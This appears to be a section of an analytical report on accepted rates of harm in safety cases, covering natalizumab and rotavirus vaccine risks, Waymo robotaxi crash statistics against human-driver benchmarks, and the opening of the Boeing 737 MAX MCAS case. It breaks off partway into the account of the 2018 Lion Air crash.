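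The American system reserves urgent attention for new information. Under the 1995 guideline, this is the purpose of fast reporting, which is ordinarily inappropriate for serious reactions that are already expected. The European system gives regulators a better chance of noticing that a known harm has become more common, but it also produces far more urgent reports.

Both systems also review a drug's whole record. In the EU, a company's periodic report must weigh the drug's benefits against its risks and estimate how many people have taken it. National authorities then assess whether there are new risks and whether known risks or the balance of benefit and risk have changed. They can leave the authorisation as it is, vary it, suspend it or revoke it. This review comes closest to reopening the argument in a safety case, and it happens on a schedule, even if no single death has prompted it.

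A labelled reaction can justify action between these reviews. Under the 1995 guideline, for example, a clinically important rise in the rate of an expected serious reaction may call for rapid contact with regulators. Labels are often too coarse to show such a rise. In European product information, a "rare" reaction is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. The rate could rise from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 1,100, a roughly eightfold increase, and the label would still be accurate.

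### Natalizumab and a fatal brain infection

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis by keeping immune cells out of the brain. FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of results from two trials that were still running. On February 28, 2005, the manufacturers suspended sales because two patients in one of the trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), one of whom had died. PML is a brain infection caused by the JC virus, which many healthy people carry without symptoms. PML usually affects people with weakened immune systems and often kills or disables them.

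The label did not mention PML, and doctors had almost never seen it in people with multiple sclerosis, so two cases were strong evidence that something was wrong. Investigators then re-examined the death of a man who had taken natalizumab in a trial for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. His doctors had attributed his death in December 2003, almost a year before the approval, to a brain tumour, but the investigators found that he had died of PML.

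To estimate how often this happened, Yousry and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, examined 3,116 trial patients and confirmed no cases beyond the original three. They put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, and warned that the risk of longer treatment was unknown. A harm this rare can easily go undetected in a trial. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that no cases will occur among 1,000 treated patients.

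In March 2006 an FDA advisory committee weighed this risk against the benefit. In the main trial of natalizumab alone, patients had 68% fewer relapses in the first year than patients on placebo, and some patients told the committee they wanted the drug back despite the danger. FDA allowed sales to resume in June 2006 with a boxed warning about PML, the most prominent kind on a US label. It also required a controlled programme called TOUCH, which registered every prescriber, infusion centre and patient. Before each infusion, a nurse had to ask about new neurological symptoms. The label recommended using natalizumab alone because both multiple sclerosis patients with PML had also been taking interferon beta.

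PML was now an expected reaction with an estimated rate, and regulators had accepted it for a defined group of patients under stated safeguards. A further death would be less significant than the first two cases, but it could still show that part of the new argument was wrong. In 2008 two patients in Europe developed PML after more than a year on natalizumab alone, so avoiding the combination with interferon did not remove the risk. Natalizumab stayed on the market, and regulators revised the warning.

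By February 2012 the company knew of 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about 100 cases, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The observed rate was still within the 2006 confidence interval, and many patients had been taking the drug for much longer than 18 months. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, therefore broke the risk down by length of treatment, past use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been infected.

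| Estimated PML cases per 1,000 patients | Months 1 to 24 of treatment | Months 25 to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies, no earlier immunosuppressants | 0.56 | 4.6 |
| Antibodies and earlier immunosuppressants | 1.6 | 11.1 |

For patients without antibodies, the estimate was 0.09 per 1,000 or less, under a hundredth of the highest figure in the table, so the average of 2.1 per 1,000 described hardly anyone's own risk. The breakdown also affects how to interpret a particular death from PML. If the patient had no antibodies, the case would be surprising and could mean that the blood test was wrong or that the patient had caught the virus since the test. A case in the highest-risk group would fit the estimate, but an investigator should still ask whether the doctor and patient had discussed stopping the drug.

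Later evidence also changed how doctors give the drug. Ryerson and colleagues (2019), using data from the TOUCH programme, found that among patients with antibodies, the rate of PML was roughly 90% lower in those who received infusions about every six weeks instead of every four. Doctors had chosen the schedules, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Even so, a risk that was tolerable when nobody knew how to lower it may be harder to justify once a simple change seems to prevent most cases.

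### Two rates of the same harm from rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the control groups. The difference could easily have been chance, but the label listed intussusception as a possible reaction. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors temporarily stop giving the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Listing intussusception on the label did not make its rate acceptable.

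In *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (2001), Murphy and colleagues compared infants who had intussusception with similar infants who did not. They found that the risk was more than 20 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated one additional case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants, and experts later settled on about 1 in 10,000.

The makers of two later vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to look for this harm. Neither trial found an increase, but even trials of this size could not rule out a small one. At RotaShield's rate of 1 in 10,000, the 34,000 or so infants who received RotaTeq in its trial would have had only three or four additional cases. Surveillance after approval did find a risk. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih et al., 2014) estimated about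 1.5 additional cases per 100,000 infants given a first dose of RotaTeq, or 1 in 65,000. If four million American infants received the vaccine each year, there would be about 60 additional cases a year, compared with 400 at RotaShield's rate.

Regulators kept the newer vaccines in use and added the risk to their labels, partly because the rate was lower than RotaShield's and partly because of the vaccines' benefits. Some estimates for the newer vaccines still reach 1 in 20,000, half of RotaShield's rate. *Intussusception Risk and Health Benefits of Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel and colleagues, 2011) attributed 96 additional cases of intussusception and 5 deaths a year in Mexico and Brazil to Rotarix. It estimated that the vaccine prevented about 80,000 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths from diarrhoea there each year.

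By the same reasoning, RotaShield might have been acceptable in poor countries even at 1 in 10,000. Rotavirus killed few American children, but Parashar and colleagues (2003) estimated that about 1 child in 293 worldwide died of it before age five. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save about 17 lives for every 10,000 children vaccinated and cause one case of intussusception, although more of those cases would be fatal where surgery was hard to reach. The American decision still ended RotaShield's prospects everywhere. An accepted rate depends on who stands to benefit and what alternatives they have, so a rate that is acceptable in one population may not be acceptable in another.

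### Can a label shift risk onto patients?

Critics of drug labels have reason to worry that listing a harm is easy for a company and can benefit it. Under US rules, once a reaction is on the label, the company reports future cases periodically instead of within 15 days. Listing the reaction may also help the company in court, where it can argue that it gave a warning. Patients, meanwhile, get a list too long to use. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) counted the reactions on 5,602 US drug labels and found an average of about 70 per label.

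American courts have not treated a warning as a complete defence. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The FDA-approved label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery. A jury found the warning inadequate because it did not tell clinicians to avoid the riskier method of injection, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Two years later, the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label. A patient's chance of compensation can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or a generic.

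The natalizumab programme is a better answer to the objection than any lawsuit, because it warned patients and also gave prescribers and nurses specific duties. The critics are right when a label does no more than warn patients about a danger that the manufacturer could reduce. Regulators can also refuse to accept a harm that the company has disclosed, as the RotaShield case shows.

### What voluntary reports can and cannot measure

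Regulators rarely learn the true number of reactions from reports, because doctors and patients don't report most of them. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The share reported also changes over time. News coverage can cause a burst of reports about a drug whose risk is unchanged, and reports often decline once a reaction is familiar. The Poisson test used for interval cancers would give false precision here, since a change in the count may reflect only a change in reporting.

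The FDA used to require a 15-day report when a serious labelled reaction became more frequent. It dropped the requirement in 1997 after concluding that these reports had not helped it identify safety problems in time.

The RotaShield reports show both the weakness and the value of a voluntary system. By early July 1999 the national vaccine database held 15 reports of intussusception, 11 of which clearly fell within the week after vaccination. CDC calculated that, with about 1.5 million doses given, chance alone should have produced 14 to 16 cases in that week. A simple comparison would have suggested that the vaccine was harmless or even protective. But CDC's staff knew that many cases would have gone unreported, and early results from studies in Minnesota and California also pointed to a higher risk, so they paused vaccination while they collected better data.

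Voluntary reports are therefore useful for detecting a possible harm but unreliable for estimating how often it occurs. To measure the rate, investigators need a comparison group, as Murphy and colleagues had, or a register of everyone exposed, which TOUCH provided for American natalizumab patients. The exposure estimates in European periodic reports supply only the denominator, and dividing an incomplete count of harms by even a good estimate of exposure gives too low a rate.

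### Consent and compensation

A patient who starts natalizumab in the TOUCH programme signs a form acknowledging the risk of PML. This helps establish who accepted the risk, since the person who may die also gets the benefit and can refuse. The value of her consent depends on what she has been told. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, and that a percentage alone cannot decide this. A patient who has antibodies and has taken natalizumab for two years needs to be told her risk at that stage, because the average she was given at the start no longer applies to her.

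Consent also covers only the treatment the doctor described. A patient who accepted the risk of PML did not agree to have a nurse skip the questions before an infusion and miss early symptoms.

People injured by vaccines are often infants, and part of the benefit of vaccination goes to others, who become less likely to catch the disease. This gives society a reason to compensate the few who are injured, even if the vaccine was well made and the decision to use it was right. In 1986 the US Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. Families don't have to prove fault. They also don't have to prove causation if the injury is listed on an official table and began within a set period. Intussusception qualifies if it begins between 1 and 21 days after the first or second dose of a rotavirus vaccine,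 unless the government shows another cause.

In return, manufacturers got substantial protection from lawsuits. Congress set the payment for a death at $250,000 without indexing it to inflation, so its real value has fallen considerably. The United States has no equivalent programme for patients harmed by ordinary drugs, so someone with PML usually has to sue or bear the loss. Japan has run a relief fund since 1980 for people seriously harmed by prescription drugs they used properly, and drug companies pay for it.

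If an infant develops intussusception ten days after a first dose of RotaTeq, the government may owe compensation even though regulators knew about and accepted that risk. The payment does not imply that the vaccine should come off the market. At first, the 1986 law covered most injuries only if they lasted more than six months, which excluded many infants who had needed surgery after RotaShield but recovered. In 2000, Congress added injuries that led to both a hospital stay and surgery. Infants who recover within days after doctors clear the blockage with an enema still generally do not qualify.

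## Robotaxi crashes measured against human drivers

Robotaxi companies compare their cars with human drivers and rarely publish a number of deaths they would consider tolerable. The accepted rate of harm therefore depends on how often people crash. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this criterion, called positive risk balance, to a German government ethics commission. The commission wrote in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it promised to cause less harm than human driving, and that the risks technology could not remove might then be acceptable. German carmakers have since used positive risk balance as their main guide to acceptable safety.

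The criterion leaves open how much safer than people the cars must be. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, mention a report that popularised a 10% improvement as enough to justify deployment. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which concluded that cars four to five times as safe as human drivers might be tolerable but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. The criterion also leaves open which human drivers to use. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and many people in old cars. The choice of roads also affects the comparison, since in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

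Among American robotaxi companies, only Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes enough mileage data for a proper comparison with human drivers. The top claim in its safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, not a better crash record than human drivers. A good record supports the safety case but doesn't replace it. Waymo explains that it uses the crash comparison to check, after deployment, whether the methods behind the safety case worked, not to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

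### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo takes its human crash rates from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts where all drivers crash more often, so a county average would be misleading. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate for each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there.

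It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, and in 2022 about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles. Counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo would make the robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

Reporting thresholds are harder to match. For years, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact. Human drivers often report nothing, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and it raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. This adjustment increases its estimated reduction in injury crashes, compared with human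 drivers, from about 74% to 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it can't improve its record by blaming other drivers. But it counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police records count human drivers' crashes the same way. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash that this rule leaves out. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The Waymo helped cause the crash, but the comparison excludes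 it because nothing touched the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway.

Waymo (2026) reported that its vehicles had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. By the end of June, the total was 271.3 million miles and the reduction was 95%. The table gives the June figures. The counts in its first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

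| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury crash with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
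| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The 95% reduction is based on only about three crashes. By the Poisson method, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement.

### Checks by other researchers

Waymo's own researchers have published earlier comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. In the other, which covered 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

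The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims, which avoids relying on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the general driving population. It had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than recent human-driven cars with modern driver-assistance features. The second comparison matters because a new car's automatic emergency braking might prevent enough crashes to hide the harm done by a poor computer driver, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. The insurance figures suggest that this accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

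The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of robotaxi crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher but based on only two crashes.

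In San Francisco, the estimated size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. They also excluded many minor Waymo crashes, so the two estimates of the reduction, 90% and 76%, are closer together than the benchmarks. Waymo does well by either method, but a claim that depends on whether the reduction is 76% or 90% would be fragile.

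About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because there was nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, which is a good answer for the overall figure. Empty cars also can't explain the 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians, because having nobody in the car doesn't protect people outside it.

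### Why the evidence on deaths is weaker

Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistical comparison. If they had caused one death in 220 million miles, the rate would be 0.45 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 2.5. That interval includes the US average of 1.26 cited in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, so the lower rate could be due to chance.

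At either end of the interval, one death would be a fairly extreme result. If the cars caused an average of 5.57 deaths over that distance, or 2.5 per 100 million miles, the chance of one death or none would be only 2.5%. If they caused an average of 0.025, or 0.01 per 100 million miles, the chance of any death at all would be only 2.5%. The same record could therefore come from cars that are far safer than human drivers or twice as deadly. At exactly the US average, the chance of one death or none would be 24%.

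Even with no deaths, Waymo would need to drive about 238 million miles to show that its death rate was below the US average. A fleet with the average rate would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

The US average is also a poor match because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It also counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, and a crash usually involves more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, the rate is one death per 200,000 miles, but each car was in a fatal crash after 100,000 miles. The Argument accuses a Bloomberg article of counting deaths for human drivers but involvement in fatal crashes for Waymo, which makes Waymo look worse. Koopman, quoted in The Argument, suggests dividing each death by the number of vehicles in the crash. By that method, Waymo had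 0.47 deaths in the 127 million miles its cars had driven by September 2025, based on one death in a seven-car crash and another in a three-vehicle crash.

The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but at the human rate it would still have had a 33% chance of having none. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, if news reports covered every case. At the human rate, it would have been expected to have about six, with about a 6% chance of two or fewer. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the injury figures.

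Defenders of the record point to those injury figures. The Argument reasons that if Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians and trigger fewer airbags, they very probably kill fewer people too. Breast screening researchers make the same kind of inference from interval cancers. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that future crashes will resemble past ones. Koopman and Widen warn that one defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could reverse it. In April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. Human drivers can't all fail at once like that, and an average over past miles gives little warning of such a failure.

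### A child struck near a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph where the speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the impact. The car braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

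According to Waymo, the car had slowed to 6 mph when it hit her, and a human driver would probably have hit her at a higher speed. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) links this claim to the company's model of an ideal human driver, who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. This limited claim is plausible because computers can react faster than people. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph also removes about seven-eighths of a car's kinetic energy.

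But the comparison begins only when the child comes into view. Koopman objects that a careful driver would already have slowed down, because it was drop-off time and there were double-parked cars, other children and a crossing guard nearby. A rough calculation supports him. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the Waymo could have stopped from just under 16 mph in the distance it took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. At 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. This assumes that the car braked equally hard and detected her at the same distance, and it relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed.

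NHTSA, which oversees vehicle recalls, opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The NTSB was also investigating and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings on March 3.

Waymo's overall record isn't detailed enough to answer NHTSA's question. The company had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, but those figures don't separate children from adults or school streets from other streets. If the safety case claims that the cars slow down around children, this crash could show that the claim is false, even though the girl walked away. The cars' other difficulties near schools also matter. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several had driven past school buses with flashing red lights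 and extended stop arms. Waymo says its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman says the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse, though he doesn't show his calculation.

### Fatal crashes that other drivers apparently caused

The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo that did not appear to be at fault. The overall record is more useful for interpreting some of these crashes than others.

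In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a traffic light, killing a person in one of them. Another of the cars was an empty Waymo. The crash is not evidence that the Waymo drives badly, because it was stopped at a red light. Investigators can establish this from the facts of the crash alone, so Waymo would not need its overall record to defend the safety case.

In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died in hospital. Waymos may slow down in ways that people behind them don't expect. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars, even though the following driver gets the blame every time. Waymo's figures show about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers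 would have, but this is its smallest improvement. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. An investigator should therefore check whether the Waymo in the Arizona crash signalled and braked normally.

In August 2026 a pedestrian died in Dallas in a crash that involved a Waymo and at least one other vehicle. The overall record is least useful for judging this crash, because Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations. The judgment depends on whether the Waymo hit the pedestrian and, if so, whether it could have stopped.

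A robotaxi can contribute to a crash even when the other driver is legally at fault. Koopman and Widen want companies to show that their cars do better than human drivers both in the crashes they cause and in crashes overall. Waymo publishes only the overall comparison and says that fault is a legal question. Understanding AI partly filled this gap by reviewing 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in most of the rest someone else also drove into it. The Santa Monica collision was the only one in which a moving Waymo hit someone or something and could plausibly bear some of the responsibility.

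### Koopman's case against relying on averages

Koopman and Widen regard positive risk balance as necessary but not enough. They also want robotaxi companies to meet these criteria:

- The cars do not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- They almost never drive negligently, and they drive defensively around other people's mistakes.
- The company follows the industry's safety standards.
- No single behaviour of the car poses an unreasonable risk, whatever the overall crash rate.
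- The company is open about crashes and accountable for them, and doesn't use test drivers or customers as scapegoats.

Risk transfer means that total harm falls while harm to some group rises. Koopman and Widen imagine that road deaths halve but everyone who still dies is a child getting on or off a school bus. Like them, a 2020 European Commission report holds that no category of road user should face more danger, even if the total falls. The objection to risk transfer is stronger for pedestrians, who get no ride in return for the risk and, unlike patients starting natalizumab, have not signed anything accepting it.

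They base their argument about negligence on how the law treats people. A driver with 40 years of perfect driving is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers held to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. This is persuasive about who should pay for a crash, but, as with vaccine injuries, a duty to pay doesn't mean that the safety case has failed. Negligence by a computer matters to the safety case because every car running the same software may repeat it in the same circumstances, whereas one person running a red light doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so.

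In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman also predicts that the public will judge robotaxis one crash at a time, by asking whether a human driver would have done better. He identifies five things the car did badly in the 2023 Cruise crash. For example, it accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, predicting that she would be out of the way in time. The human driver beside it made the same mistake, but Koopman argues that no reasonable person would have forgotten about a woman they had just run over and driven on with her under the car.

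Koopman's forecast of public opinion doesn't show that a robotaxi's safety case is wrong. Koopman concedes that most drivers think they are above average and that hindsight will affect their judgment. Asking whether any competent driver would have avoided the mistake is more useful to an investigator, because a yes suggests a specific fault. A good average safety record can conceal such a fault for a long time if the circumstances that trigger it are rare.

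### Replies from defenders of the record

Waymo can answer part of the argument about risk transfer with its own data, which show large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately. The IIHS data include too few crashes with cyclists to confirm this for them. Waymo had three reportable ones, a rate 19% above the human rate, with a confidence interval from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo's comparison has no separate figures for smaller groups, such as road workers, schoolchildren and people with disabilities.

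The Argument agrees with the complaint that robotaxis make mistakes no human would make, but raises the question of how often this happens compared with the dangerous things that people do and robotaxis don't. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect robotaxis to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

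These are good reasons for a city not to ban Waymo after one terrible crash, because people would still make the trips, many of them in more dangerous cars. But they are much weaker reasons to tolerate a fault that engineers could fix. Kris Kusano, who oversees Waymo's safety data research, told the Los Angeles Times that the company looks at every crash and close call and tries to improve the cars.

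Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, usually acts against a specific dangerous behaviour rather than a vehicle's overall crash rate. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled cars because their software let them pass stop signs without fully stopping.

However, correcting one behaviour can create a new hazard. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph. It stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made the cars less likely to move after a collision because a Cruise car had dragged a woman in San Francisco. If so, a rule that would have prevented the dragging also kept the Waymo on the teenager's foot.

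In 2025 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies were transparent about safety (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). She may be right, but her prediction doesn't set an accepted rate or specify how many deaths or what kind, and the people most at risk have not been asked. Her condition about transparency is easier to check. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, whereas Tesla removes the description of what happened from its crash reports to NHTSA. Koopman is less optimistic than Mawakana and thinks the first death that is clearly Waymo's fault could threaten the company's survival.

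Most of Waymo's competitors have no comparable average to cite. On January 17, 2026, a robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, hit the door of a parked car as the driver opened it. The driver said the robotaxi also hit his hand, which Zoox denied. The company called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open and slowed down or moved over, and notes that outsiders can't tell without the video. Zoox has driven much less than Waymo, so its safety argument has to rely far more on design, testing and investigating individual crashes like this one.

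### A freeway ban without an injury

In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, although Waymo said their construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the problem, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports. It resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On November 5 three Waymos entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on November 11, calling Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an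 imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Its 95% reduction in serious crashes covers only surface streets, so it was not evidence that the cars were safe on freeways, and the repeated entries into construction zones had already shown that the earlier fix didn't work.

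## The Boeing 737 MAX and a risk that was wrongly tolerated

California acted against Waymo once a fix failed, without waiting for an injury. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), however, left the Boeing 737 MAX in service after one crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The agency expected Boeing to correct the software involved within months. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first, killing 157 people.

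The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a conventional flight control system that followed rules written by engineers and did not use machine learning. The case is still relevant to AI systems because the FAA relied on people to catch a software failure, and kept relying on them after a crash gave it reason to doubt that they could.

### What MCAS did and what Boeing assumed about pilots

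The MAX has larger engines than older 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing wanted it to feel like the older planes so that airlines could save on pilot training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes Daniel Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, as saying this was why Boeing's engineers added MCAS.

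MCAS acted on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor reported a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down on a plane that was flying normally, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected the plane's pitch. Hamilton (2022), in *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report of Boeing 737 MAX*, explains that both crashes began with a sensor failure of this kind.

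Boeing counted on the pilots as the backup. Boeing and the FAA assumed that a crew would recognise the problem within one second and respond within three, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's record of a December 2019 hearing. The right response was to follow an existing checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves without a command from the crew.

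Boeing had reason to doubt those times. In late 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA or its customers. One slow response doesn't establish a failure rate, but a test pilot is unlikely to respond more slowly than the average airline pilot.

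The safety assessment had other gaps, which Boeing listed for the FAA in December 2018. Its engineers had identified false sensor readings as a possible failure but had not analysed them in their assessment of single and multiple failures. They had judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than one. They had also finished the analysis before changing MCAS during flight tests and did not redo it. Boeing maintained that none of this broke the rules.

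Pilots in the two crashes also faced several warnings at once. *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board concluded Boeing had not adequately considered how these warnings would affect pilots' responses.

### From the first crash to the grounding

The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew recovered from a mistaken activation of the MCAS software. On October 29, 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 as the pilots tried to counter it, and the plane hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff.

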